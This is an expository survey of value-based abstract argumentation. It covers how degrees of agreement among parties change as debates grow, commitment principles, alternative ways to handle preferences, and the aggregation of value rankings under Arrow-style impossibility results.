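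The number *s* covers only arguments that everyone accepts, because shared indecision can easily disappear. Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*, and two people have no preferences among the three values. Both are undecided about all three arguments, so they agree fully on the topic {*a*}. A new argument *d* then attacks *c*. One person still has no preferences, so for them *d* defeats *c* and they accept *a*. The other ranks *c*'s value above *d*'s and remains undecided about *a*. Minimal agreement falls from 1 to 0, although *d* attacks nothing that either person had accepted.

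### Simulated debates

The limits describe the worst case. To see what usually happens, Kampik and Nieves expanded random disputes, built in much the same way as those in their test of single values. Each dispute began with three agents, again with five preferences each, and a graph of 1 to 10 arguments. The program then added 1 to 15 arguments and gave each agent roughly one new preference per new argument. The program ran 30 times for each number of added arguments. In one version the topic stayed fixed, and in the other each new argument had a 50% chance of being added to it.

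Median agreement changed least and minimal agreement most. Agreement was less stable when the topic grew. Adding arguments did not clearly lead to larger changes in minimal or mean agreement. With a fixed topic it may have led to smaller ones, though Kampik and Nieves treat this as speculation. They conclude that "disagree and commit" may work, but that a group cannot assume all its members will stay satisfied.

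Part of the difference between the three degrees comes from how they are defined. With three parties and four topic arguments, for example, the median can vary only half as much as the minimum, because it ranges from 3/4 to 1 and the minimum ranges from 1/2 to 1. Kampik and Nieves also plotted the changes on the relative scale from their test of single values, but that scale starts at 0, so it does not correct for the different lowest possible values.

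As in that test, the results do not show whether agreement rose or fell. Some runs with a fixed topic could not show any change because the topic was empty, and agreement on an empty topic is 1 by definition. Each argument had a 50% chance of being in the topic, so small graphs often had an empty one. If all starting sizes were equally likely and the program kept runs with empty topics, the topic was empty in about one run in ten.

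The simulated debates differ from real ones in other ways. New arguments could attack old ones, but old arguments never attacked new ones, so nobody could answer a new objection with a point already made. Each argument also had its own value, as in the earlier test. The simulation gives a first idea of which degree of agreement is most fragile, but its averages don't predict how long a real group's agreement will last.

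### Promising to keep earlier conclusions

A group could also make its agreement more stable by having its members promise not to change their minds too easily, since some changes of verdict look unreasonable. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2021), Kampik gives the example of an adviser who has to tell a company which product to launch. Studies predict that the first product will do better than the second, so the argument for the first (*a*) attacks the argument for the second (*b*), and the adviser recommends the first. The company then develops a third product. Customers tend to prefer the third to the first, but the second to the third, so the argument for the third (*c*) attacks *a*, and *b* attacks *c*. The arguments now form a ring, so the only preferred extension is empty. The adviser recommends launching nothing, although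 the company has more products to choose from than before.

Cautious monotony does not rule this out, because *c* attacks *a*. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) takes a stricter principle, *reference independence*, from economics. In its simplest form, a party that accepts none of the new arguments should keep its old verdict. Otherwise a manipulator could overturn a conclusion with arguments that nobody ends up accepting. Preferred extensions violate the principle, and Kampik and Nieves trace the problem to cycles of attacks. A party with a complete value ranking already satisfies the principle if no cycle stays within one value, so it needs no promise to protect it from this kind of manipulation.

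For the adviser, Kampik proposes adding an "annihilator", a dummy argument that attacks *c*. This breaks the ring and restores the first recommendation. But nothing in the market research counts against *c* more than against *a* or *b*. If the company had started with the first and third products, the adviser would have recommended the third, and the same method would have kept that recommendation when the second product arrived. The recommendation therefore depends on the order in which the products appeared. Kampik says it would be better to wait for more information, but he thinks an adviser should be able to give a reasonable answer at any time.

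Kampik and Nieves extend the idea to groups. In their approach, agents can commit to a principle even if their usual way of reaching verdicts violates it, and should then depart from that method as little as possible. One such principle lets an agent abandon a conclusion only if it accepts an attacker whose defence ultimately rests on arguments that nothing attacks. In their example, three agents with different rules for reaching verdicts all accept *a*, *b* and *c*. Two new, self-contradictory arguments then attack these three. If the agents have committed to the principle, minimal, mean and median agreement all stay at 1. Otherwise, minimal agreement falls to 1/3, and mean and median agreement fall to 2/3.

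The promise seems sensible here, because an argument that contradicts itself is a poor reason to change one's mind. But the same principle can protect a conclusion that everyone has good reason to drop. Suppose a committee plans to meet on Friday (*a*). One member then says that the chair will be in Paris that day (*b*), and another says that the chair will be in Rome (*c*). Arguments *b* and *c* attack each other, and both attack *a*. Kampik and Nieves use a graph of this shape to show that preferred extensions violate the principle. Each preferred extension contains either *b* or *c*, either of which rules out the meeting. But neither *b* nor *c* has any defence except itself, so members who have made the promise must keep *a* and meet on Friday, although the chair will be away whichever claim is true.

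Here, the commitment keeps the agreement stable by having the group disregard reasons. This is especially risky if the group first agreed with little information, since later arguments may reveal a real disagreement. Kampik and Nieves do not claim that every application should enforce consistency with earlier choices.

Parties can avoid most of this problem by making a weaker promise, to choose the extension closest to their earlier verdict when they have several. Someone who is undecided between equality and enterprise and has agreed to raise taxes can stay with that choice as long as {*R*} remains one of their extensions. Kampik and Gabbay, in *The Degrees of Monotony-Dilemma in Abstract Argumentation*, introduce a measure for keeping as much of one's earlier conclusions as a given rule for verdicts permits. In the committee's case, this promise would not keep the Friday meeting, because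 no preferred extension contains *a*.

People can also promise to act on a decision without promising to keep believing the arguments for it, as managers do when they "disagree and commit". The group can then rely on its members to act, while they can still report their real verdicts. The group can therefore still treat a fall in the degree of agreement as a sign that it should reconsider.

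## What the model assumes about values and attacks

Value-based argumentation deletes attacks that fail, gives each argument exactly one value, takes values and rankings as given, and assumes that all parties consider the same arguments. Other researchers have built models that drop one or another of these assumptions. The choice of model can change both the verdicts and the degree of agreement, even when nobody changes their mind.

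### Accepting an argument and its attacker

In the four-argument example, *d* attacks *c*, but Cleo accepts both because she prefers *c*'s value to *d*'s. Amgoud and Vesic object to such results in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* and require that nobody accept both an argument and its attacker. Cleo's preference may be a good reason to choose *c* over *d*, but it does not make the two compatible.

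Their remedy is to reverse the attack. If *d* attacks *c*, *c* does not attack back and Cleo prefers *c*, then *c* defeats *d*. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare deletion and reversal with two other options, one in which *d*'s attack succeeds despite the preference and one in which *c* and *d* defeat each other. If two arguments attack each other, all four options delete the attack on the preferred one. Ann's and Ben's verdicts therefore stay the same, because their preferences concern only the mutual attack between *a* and *b*.

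Kampik and Nieves mention that such alternatives exist but do not apply them to their example. Doing so gives these results:

| Attack on a preferred argument | Cleo's extensions | Minimal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | {*a*, *c*, *d*} | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Reversed | {*a*, *c*} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Succeeds anyway | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Made mutual | {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *d*} | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1 |

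Reversal lowers mean agreement to 2/3, the lowest possible score for three parties, and Ben and Cleo now disagree about all four arguments. Minimal and median agreement stay the same because they were already at their lowest possible values. The impact of *c*'s value on mean agreement doubles from −1/12 to −1/6, equal to the impact of *a*'s or *b*'s value. In the last two rows, Cleo can accept {*a*, *d*}, as Ann does, so agreement rises and *c*'s value has no impact.

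Reversal can make a party reject an argument that nothing attacks. Under deletion every party accepts *d*, but under reversal Cleo rejects it only because it attacks something she prefers. Kaci and colleagues give an example in which this seems wrong. A parent won't let a child watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes, and the child replies that the school has cancelled them. Even if the parent's argument carries more weight, it doesn't address the cancellation, so the parent needs a new argument to keep the ban.

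If a one-way attack succeeds even when the attacking argument is less preferred, values matter only where two arguments attack each other. No two arguments do so in Christie's version of the insulin case, so both parties would agree that Hal was not justified, however they ranked life and property. Kaci and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unnatural for a less preferred argument to win.

They still see an advantage in this option. A party that adds preferences keeps everything in its grounded extension, which is useful if a program asks people about their preferences one at a time. Reversal lacks this property. If *a* attacks *b*, a person without preferences accepts *a* but gives it up after coming to prefer *b*. Deletion also lacks the property, although Kaci and colleagues' results list it as having it. In the red and blue example, a party with no preferences accepts A and C but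 gives up C once it prefers blue to red.

The argument for deletion is that people often accept an objection and go ahead anyway. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a British debate about whether to install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. One objection is that cameras intrude on privacy. A government that ranks life above freedom can install them, but it has only outweighed the objection, not refuted it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think reversal loses this distinction. They add that the objection can still affect the decision. If the government could also afford to save lives by educating drivers, it would choose education, because that would not require overriding privacy.

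Reversal has a similar effect in the case of Hal and Carla. In Christie's version, the life-first party would have to reject *B*, the argument that it is wrong to infringe someone's property rights, even though it only thinks that saving a life matters more. One party would accept {*A*, *D*} and the other {*A*, *C*}. They would now disagree about *C* and *D* instead of *B* and *C*, but minimal agreement on the four arguments would still be 3/4, so the score can stay the same when the source of a group's disagreement changes.

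A group can measure how far its members agree about what to act on by keeping deletion and comparing only their effective arguments, which are the accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. Cleo's are *a* and *c*, because *d*'s attack on *c* fails. The scores are then 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, the same as under reversal. The two methods differ if *d* also defeats a fifth argument, *e*. Cleo then rejects *e* under deletion, because she still accepts *d*, but she can accept *e* under reversal, because *c* defeats *d*. The choice between the methods depends on whether an outweighed argument should still count against other arguments.

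In *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken use all attacks, including failed ones, to determine which arguments a party can accept together, but require a party to defend its arguments only against attacks that succeed. Their framework builds arguments from premises and rules, but if we apply the same idea directly to Cleo's graph, she has two largest sets to choose from, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*}. Her preference makes *d*'s attack on *c* fail, but she can still choose *d* instead of *c*. The scores are the same as in the last two rows of the table.

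### Arguments that serve several values

In Kaci and van der Torre's extension of the model, an argument can promote several values, or none if its only role is to attack other arguments. A ranking of values then no longer determines how arguments compare. Suppose the argument for compensating Carla (*C*) promotes both property and fairness, and a party ranks property above fairness. If that ranking meant that every argument for property beats every argument for fairness, *C* would have to beat itself.

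Kaci and van der Torre therefore consider two weaker readings of "property ranks above fairness":

- At least one argument for property beats every argument for fairness. They combine this with an "optimistic" method, which ranks each argument as high as the preferences allow.
- Every argument for property beats at least one argument for fairness. They combine this with a "pessimistic" method, which ranks each argument as low as the preferences allow.

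An argument that promotes no value ends up at the top under the first method and at the bottom under the second.

The main example is about whether to watch a football match the night before an exam. One argument for watching is that the speaker wants to discuss the match with friends, which serves both enjoyment and social life. The arguments against are that the exam is the next day, which concerns education, and that too much television is unhealthy, which serves both health and time alone. The speaker ranks education above enjoyment, social life above time alone, and health above short-term pleasure. Under the optimistic method, the grounded extension includes both arguments against watching. Under the pessimistic method, it includes neither, and the question stays open. The two grounded extensions differ on two of the eight arguments in the dispute, so comparing them would give two people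 with identical values and preferences a similarity of only 3/4 if they used different methods.

The insulin case shows that giving an argument a second value can change how much the parties agree. In Coleman's version, both parties accept *A* and *C*, so they agree fully that Hal was justified. Suppose instead that *C* serves fairness as well as property, and both parties rank fairness last. Under the optimistic method, the best argument for fairness must rank below the best argument for life. *C* is the only argument for fairness, so it ranks below both *A* and *B* and can no longer defeat *B*. The property-first party then accepts {*B*, *C*}, and the life-first party accepts all three arguments. Minimal agreement on whether Hal was justified falls from 1 to 0.

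Oddly, *C* becomes weaker because it serves an additional good. Under the pessimistic method, the same preferences contradict each other. Kaci and van der Torre then treat the arguments as equally strong, so all attacks succeed and agreement stays at 1. Agreement also stays at 1 if we compare arguments by the most preferred value each serves, a method Kaci and van der Torre mention but consider ad hoc.

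Atkinson and Bench-Capon avoid these choices by writing a separate argument for each value. In the speed-camera debate, there are three arguments for installing cameras: one from saving lives, one from making drivers obey the limits, and one from the government's budget. This keeps the ranking simple but can understate agreement on the policy. Suppose one person accepts only the argument from lives and another only the argument from the budget. If the topic consists of these two arguments, minimal agreement is 1/2, although both people want cameras. Measuring agreement on the policy requires a topic with a single item for the decision, which a person counts as accepting if they accept any argument for it.

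### Arguing about rankings and labels

The original model takes each party's ranking as given, but people also argue about which values should come first. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, allow this by letting an argument attack an attack. In their example, the BBC predicts sunshine and CNN predicts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. One speaker says that the BBC is more trustworthy, an argument that attacks the CNN forecast's attack on the BBC forecast. The other replies that CNN is statistically more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This last argument settles the preference in CNN's favor, so the speakers should expect rain.

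A preference between values works in the same way. "Equality ranks above enterprise" attacks the attack of *L* on *R* in the tax debate, and the opposite preference attacks the attack of *R* on *L*. The two preferences also attack each other. A further argument, which represents a party's whole ranking, determines which one prevails, and people can dispute that ranking too. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that one can translate such a dispute into an ordinary Dung framework by adding statements such as "*L* defeats *R*" as arguments.

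This also makes it easier to defend a conclusion without choosing a ranking. Suppose *x* rests on life, *y* and *z* rest on property, and *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z* and *z* attacks *x*. *x* is accepted under every complete ranking, but earlier dialogue games required its defender to commit to one. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's version, the defender first answers *z* by ranking life above property. The opponent can only reply that property ranks above life. The defender then withdraws the first answer and uses *y* to defeat *z*. The opponent cannot use *x* against *y* because they have just ranked property above life. The defender wins and can still rank the two values either way.

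The effect of this on a degree of agreement depends on whose rankings the graph contains. Modgil and Bench-Capon show that if the graph contains an argument for every complete ranking, and no cycle of attacks stays within one value, each ranking produces its own preferred extension. An argument is then objectively acceptable exactly when all the extensions contain it. But if both sides in the tax debate use this graph, they have the same extensions, so each side counts as fully satisfied with either policy. Agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 even though the two sides haven't settled their disagreement. To measure that disagreement, we have to give each side only the argument for its own ranking.

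Agreement can also rise for a better reason, which is that one side has changed its ranking. If someone finds an argument that defeats "enterprise ranks above equality" for both sides, both can accept *R*, and agreement rises to 1. If the sides disagree about the new argument, the dispute continues one level higher. Settling a ranking also becomes a normal expansion, because it adds the new preference as an argument. A party can keep its old verdict as long as the new preference defeats none of the arguments or statements about defeat that the verdict relies on.

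People may also disagree about which value an argument promotes. Suppose two people both rank property above life and fairness, but one thinks compensation promotes property and the other thinks it promotes fairness. In Coleman's version, the first accepts {*A*, *C*} and the second accepts {*B*, *C*}, so minimal agreement on whether Hal was justified is 0. If we remove the preferences involving property, all attacks succeed and agreement becomes 1. Property therefore has an impact of −1, although both people rank it the same. A mediator who relied on this figure would discuss how important property is, when the two people actually disagree about which value compensation promotes.

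The original model cannot represent this dispute, because an argument has the same label for everyone. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) uses a logical language called DefLog, in which people can support or attack the claim that something promotes a value. Verheij's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A believer in free markets could say it harms the housing market by inflating prices. The VVD, the party one would expect to hold this view, long opposed phasing the deduction out. Verheij thinks a key reason was that the deduction lowers the taxes of people with high incomes. His model includes both effects of the policy, and a supporter can use a preference for low taxes to attack the argument about the housing market.

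Values are also statements in Verheij's model, so the topic can include them. In the red and blue example, one party accepts A and C and the other accepts A and B, so minimal agreement on the three arguments is 2/3. But both verdicts promote red and blue, so agreement about which values the outcome promotes is 1. Verheij expects that one can prove that his translation matches Bench-Capon's model exactly, but he does not give a proof.

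Atkinson and Bench-Capon handle such disputes while they build the graph. They list 17 critical questions that people can ask about a proposed action, including whether its goal promotes the stated value and whether that value is legitimate. They use some of these questions in their online consultation tools to find out whether someone who rejects a policy doubts the facts, the expected effects or the values behind it. This works well if the participants can agree on the answers, but otherwise a single graph with fixed labels hides part of their disagreement.

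### Parties that build different arguments

Values may also influence which arguments people come up with. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, study people who select information that fits their values. In their model, each agent scores each statement on every value, sets a minimum score for each value, and argues only from statements that meet every minimum. For example, a person who cares little about the taste of coffee sets a low minimum and drinks any cup, including a bad one that someone with a high minimum would reject.

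In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek combine this filter with ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules. An agent whose values exclude a premise drops it, argues for its negation, and stops using defeasible rules that contain it. In one of their examples, the premises are *b*, *d* and *f*. One can infer *a* from *f*, *c* from either *a* and *b* together or *d* alone, and *e* from *c*. Of the two agents, whom we can call Iris and Jon, Iris excludes *d* and Jon excludes nothing.

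Iris builds six arguments and Jon builds eight. Both accept all their own arguments and both conclude *c* and *e*, but Jon has two ways of reaching each conclusion and Iris has one. They share five arguments. Wallner and colleagues take these shared arguments as the collective outcome, but we can also measure partial agreement if we count an argument that someone does not build as one they leave out:

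| Topic | Minimal agreement |
|---|---|
| The conclusions *c* and *e* | 1 |
| All nine arguments that either agent builds | 7/9 |
| The premise *d* and its negation | 1/2 |
| The five arguments that both agents build | 1 |

If the modeller includes only arguments that everyone builds, the score does not reflect their disagreement. The idea of removing a value still applies, because an agent who is indifferent to a value excludes no statement because of that value. If Iris became indifferent to the values that exclude *d*, she would build the same eight arguments as Jon, and agreement on all nine would rise to 1.

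Zurek and Wyner do not claim that the statements an agent selects are true, and Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms and strict rules from the filter, so choosing premises by their values need not be the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon's rule about facts was meant to prevent. They see the two models as complementary, because a ranking represents disagreement about ends and a filter represents disagreement about how to describe the facts. A shared graph suits a public debate, where everyone can hear every argument, better than people who have prepared their cases separately.

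Agents who use different premises can also agree on a conclusion without sharing any defence of it. In another example from Wallner and colleagues, *c* counts against *d*, and both *a* and *b* count against *c*. The first agent excludes *b* and uses *a* to defend *d*, while the second excludes *a* and uses *b*. Both accept *d*, so agreement on it is 1. But if someone refutes *a*, only the second agent can still defend *d*, and minimal agreement falls to 0.

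## Combining several value rankings into one

The degrees of agreement compare verdicts and leave each party with its own ranking. Some groups want a single ranking for all their members, for example a jury that has to publish its reasons or a council that has to instruct its officials. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi compare two ways to reach a collective view:

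- The group merges its members' rankings, then uses the merged ranking to decide which attacks succeed.
- Each member works out a defeat graph, and the group merges the graphs.

*Social Welfare Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2013) had already proposed the first route, using methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. The second route needs less information because members report only which attacks they think succeed, so it also works for experts who would rather not reveal their values.

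### The diesel ban

The main example comes from Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. A city is considering a ban on diesel cars to reduce air pollution:

- *A* (environment): The city should ban diesel cars.
- *B* (fairness): Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford to change their cars.
- *C* (fairness): The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans.
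- *D* (infrastructure): Electric cars would need too many new charging stations.
- *E* (infrastructure): The city can build charging stations.
- *F* (economy): The city cannot afford any additional costs.
- *G* (environment): Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it takes.

*B* and *D* attack *A*, *C* attacks *B*, *E* attacks *D*, *F* attacks *C* and *E*, and *F* and *G* attack each other. Without values, the graph has two preferred extensions, {*A*, *C*, *E*, *G*} and {*B*, *D*, *F*}, so it does not determine which arguments to accept.

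Three experts rank the values as follows:

- Expert 1: economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment
- Expert 2: economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure
- Expert 3: fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi merge these rankings with the *Borda rule*, under which each expert gives a value one point for every value she ranks below it. Economy gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points, fairness 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, environment 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 and infrastructure 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The merged ranking is therefore economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure.

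The table shows which attacks succeed. *C*'s attack on *B* and *E*'s attack on *D* succeed for everyone, because the two arguments in each pair share a value.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Merged ranking | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* on *A* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *D* on *A* | yes | no | no | no | no |
| *F* on *C* | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *F* on *E* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
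| *F* on *G* | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *G* on *F* | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Verdict | {*B*, *D*, *F*} | {*A*, *B*, *D*, *F*} | {*A*, *C*, *E*, *G*} | {*B*, *D*, *F*} | {*B*, *D*, *F*} |

Both methods give the same graph here. When rankings are complete, an attack between arguments with different values succeeds for an expert exactly when she ranks the attacker's value higher. Voting on an attack therefore amounts to voting on which of two values ranks higher, and here the majority on every pair agrees with the Borda ranking.

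In the collective graph, *F* defeats *C*, so *B* is accepted and defeats *A*. The panel therefore rejects the ban, although two of its three members accept it. Expert 2 ignores the artisans' objection because she ranks environment above fairness. Expert 3 thinks the objection counts but a subsidy answers it. The collective graph combines the majority view that the objection counts with the majority view that the city cannot afford the subsidy, but only Expert 1 holds both views.

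Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi say that choosing between their two routes resembles the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group's collective views on the premises conflict with its collective view on the conclusion. The diesel panel has the same problem whichever route it takes.

### Votes that no ranking can explain

Voting on attacks can also produce a graph that does not fit any ranking of the values. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, illustrates this with three arguments in a ring, each with its own value. Let *a* attack *b*, *b* attack *c* and *c* attack *a*, and suppose three parties rank the values as follows:

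| Ranking | Only attack that succeeds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *a*'s, *c*'s, *b*'s | *a* on *b* | {*a*, *c*} |
| *b*'s, *a*'s, *c*'s | *b* on *c* | {*a*, *b*} |
| *c*'s, *b*'s, *a*'s | *c* on *a* | {*b*, *c*} |

Two of the three parties delete each attack, so a majority vote deletes them all. No single ranking could do the same, because it would have to put *b*'s value above *a*'s, *c*'s above *b*'s and *a*'s above *c*'s. The group therefore accepts all three arguments, although every member rejects one.

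The vote can also keep too many attacks. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* all attack one another. One party ranks *a*'s value first, then *b*'s, then *c*'s; the second ranks *b*'s first, then *c*'s, then *a*'s; and the third ranks *c*'s first, then *a*'s, then *b*'s. The majority keeps the attacks of *a* on *b*, *b* on *c* and *c* on *a*, and deletes the rest. Each party accepts one argument, but the group accepts none because the remaining attacks form a cycle, which a complete ranking of the values would have broken.

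Requiring more or less support than a majority does not solve the problem. For example, if an attack needs the support of 10% of the parties, the problem can still arise with 20 parties and a ring of 20 arguments. When each party keeps a different one of the 20 attacks, every attack has only 5% support, so the vote deletes them all.

### Arrow's theorem and the first impossibility result

These failures are closely related to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any collection of complete rankings into one complete ranking, and it uses three conditions:

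- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks one item above another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: how the group ranks two items depends only on how each member ranks those two.
- *No dictator*: no single member's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three if there are at least three items to rank.

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi restate the conditions for merging defeat graphs. Unanimity now means the group keeps an attack if every member does, and independence means whether the group keeps an attack depends only on which members keep it. They add a fourth condition, *justifiability*: if every member's graph comes from a ranking of the values, the group's graph must also come from some ranking. Their first result is that no rule for merging graphs satisfies all four conditions.

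The proof uses three arguments that all attack one another, each with its own value. Of the two attacks between any pair, a party keeps only the one from the argument whose value it prefers. A party's defeat graph therefore determines its whole ranking, and any collection of rankings corresponds to a collection of graphs. If a rule for merging graphs always gives a justifiable result, that result determines a collective ranking in the same way, so the rule also merges rankings. If the rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator when it merges graphs, the same is true when it merges rankings, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

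### The second impossibility result

Merging the rankings always gives a justifiable graph, because the group derives its graph from the merged ranking. However, the result can depend on preferences that do not affect any member's view of the dispute.

Suppose Expert 2 moves infrastructure above fairness in her ranking. No attack in the diesel dispute connects these two values, so her defeat graph stays the same. But fairness now gets 4 points instead of 5, which ties it with environment. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi break ties in favour of environment, so *B*'s attack on *A* now fails and the panel accepts the ban, even though the experts agree and disagree about the same attacks as before.

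Their second result shows that this is hard to avoid. If a rule for merging rankings always gives the same collective graph when the members' graphs are the same, it must satisfy independence. Otherwise, there would be two collections of rankings such that each member ranks some pair of values the same way in both, but the group does not. In a dispute whose only attacks are between two arguments with those values, the members' graphs would be the same for both collections, but the group's graph would differ. By Arrow's theorem, a rule that satisfies independence and unanimity for three or more values has a dictator.

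The problem does not arise if there are only two values, or if every pair of values is opposed in at least one attack, because each defeat graph then determines a complete ranking. The diesel dispute nearly meets the second condition, since five of its six pairs of values are opposed in an attack.

### Which condition to give up

Few groups would accept a dictator, and giving up unanimity would mean overriding a preference that everyone shares. Realistically, then, a group has to give up either justifiability or independence.

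A group that votes on attacks gives up justifiability. This may not matter if the group needs only a decision. It can check afterwards whether some ranking fits the result, and in the diesel case one does. But if no ranking fits, the group cannot explain its decision by saying which values it puts first. It may also lose the guarantee of exactly one verdict.

Independence seems easier to give up. It requires the group to judge each attack separately, but attacks that involve the same values are connected. For example, a party that ranks fairness above environment and environment above infrastructure must also rank fairness above infrastructure. A rule that ignores these connections will sometimes produce inconsistent group judgments.

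There are several ways to give up independence, including the Borda rule. Another, which Lisowski describes, is to choose, from the defeat graphs that some ranking can produce, the one with the smallest average distance from the members' graphs. In the diesel case, this gives the same graph as the Borda rule. A third is to adopt the graph of the most representative member. If that means the member whose graph differs least from the others, Experts 1 and 2 tie, since each one's graph differs from her colleagues' graphs on six attacks in total. Expert 1 rejects the ban and Expert 2 accepts it, so the tie-break would decide whether the group accepts the ban.

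The main drawback of giving up independence is that members may gain by misreporting their rankings. If Expert 2 cares mainly about the ban, she can get it accepted by claiming to rank infrastructure above fairness. Nobody could detect the lie from her defeat graph, because her true and claimed rankings produce the same graph. Lisowski found that most intuitive rules for merging rankings are open to manipulation in general, although making a successful lie hard to compute is not difficult.

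### Recovering rankings from graphs

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi also propose an intermediate method. Each member submits a defeat graph. For each graph, the group finds a value ranking that fits it, then merges these rankings and derives a collective graph from the merged ranking. Members do not have to state their values, and the collective graph is always justifiable.

Several rankings may fit the same graph, so someone has to choose between them, and the group's decision can depend on a preference that nobody stated. In the diesel case, two rankings fit Expert 1's graph, two fit Expert 2's and one fits Expert 3's, which gives four combinations. Under the Borda rule, three of them lead to rejecting the ban. The fourth, the variant described above, ends in a tie, and the tie-break leads to accepting the ban.

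One could instead average the points over all the rankings that fit an expert's graph. Fairness would then get 5 points and environment 4, so the panel would reject the ban without an arbitrary choice between rankings. This still involves guessing what the experts think, but it gives even-handed treatment to any two values whose order can't be determined from an expert's graph.

The result may also depend on which value each argument promotes. If the group knows only the members' graphs, different ways of labelling arguments with values may fit those graphs and lead to different collective graphs. With at least four values, no unanimous, non-dictatorial rule for merging rankings can prevent this. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi therefore fix both the labels and the choice of rankings in advance. The middle route then inherits any of these properties that the merging rule has: unanimity, independence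 and equal treatment of members. Arrow's theorem still applies, so a group that uses the Borda rule gives up independence.

### Whether values explain the disagreement

Both the middle route and the condition of justifiability assume that the members' graphs differ because they rank values differently. Airiau and colleagues study how to test this by asking whether one shared set of attacks, one assignment of values to arguments and one ranking per member could together produce all the reported graphs. Members may leave some values unranked and may know about different arguments.

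If the original attacks are known and each argument can have its own value, a party's graph passes the test when it meets three conditions:

- The party has not added any attacks.
- The deleted attacks do not form a cycle.
- No chain of deleted attacks leads from one argument to another that it still attacks in the party's graph.

The last condition follows from transitivity. If a party deletes *a*'s attack on *b* and *b*'s attack on *c*, it must prefer *b*'s value to *a*'s and *c*'s value to *b*'s. It must then also prefer *c*'s value to *a*'s and delete any attack by *a* on *c*.

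Sometimes a graph passes only if the party's ranking leaves some values uncompared. Suppose *a* attacks *b* and *c*, *b* attacks *c*, and a party deletes only the attack of *a* on *c*. The party must prefer *c*'s value to *a*'s. If its ranking were complete, keeping the other two attacks would require it to rank *a*'s value at least as high as *b*'s and *b*'s at least as high as *c*'s, which contradicts that preference. The graph therefore passes only if the party does not compare *b*'s value with either of the other two.

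Other disagreements cannot be explained by values. If one party keeps all three attacks in a ring and another deletes them all, no values or rankings can account for both graphs. The parties must disagree about something else, such as the facts or the meaning of an argument, and merging their values would not address that disagreement.

A computer can run the test quickly when the number of values is unlimited, because it can check each party separately. Limiting the number of values can make the test harder. Whenever a party deletes an attack, the two arguments involved must have different values, much as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. Airiau and colleagues use this similarity to prove that the problem is NP-complete when the limit is three or more values and the parties may know about different arguments. The test is quick again when the limit is two values and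 all parties know about the same arguments.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Passing is weak evidence that values cause the disagreement, especially if every argument can have its own value, because many graphs will then pass. Airiau and colleagues suggest that groups use the result to choose between methods of merging graphs.

### Merging numerical weights

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which do not show how strongly people hold their preferences. Some methods ask for numbers instead. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder by a list of weights and scores an outcome by multiplying each of its features by the weight for that feature and adding up the results. The group's weights are the averages of its members' weights. If **u**ᵢ is the list of weights of stakeholder *i*,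 **x** describes an outcome and *m* is the number of stakeholders, then

> (1/*m*) Σᵢ (**u**ᵢ · **x**) = ((1/*m*) Σᵢ **u**ᵢ) · **x**

The average of the stakeholders' scores equals the score under the average weights, so an allocation policy that maximises the group's score also maximises average welfare.

This method avoids Arrow's result by assuming that different people's numbers are comparable. It scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. Someone who cares about only one feature then gives it a weight of 1, and someone who cares equally about four gives each a weight of 1/2. The choice of scale affects how much influence each person has on the average. If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, the second person would give each feature only 1/4 and have less influence.

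*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts two views of how a society should compare people's welfare. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to add up people's welfare, which requires knowing how much each person gains or loses. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, which requires knowing only who is worse off than whom. Mean agreement is closer to Harsanyi's view and minimal agreement to Rawls's. Both measures also rely on a comparison between people, because they assume that a satisfaction of 3/4 is equally good for everyone.

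Adding up welfare scores can give a few people with strong opinions too much influence, a problem that *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls fanaticism. One alternative is to multiply the scores. Suppose one policy gives three people scores of 1, 1 and 10, and another gives each of them 3. The first has the larger sum, 12 against 9, but the second has the larger product, 27 against 10. Multiplying protects people who would do badly more than adding does, but less than a rule that compares policies by their worst-off members first.

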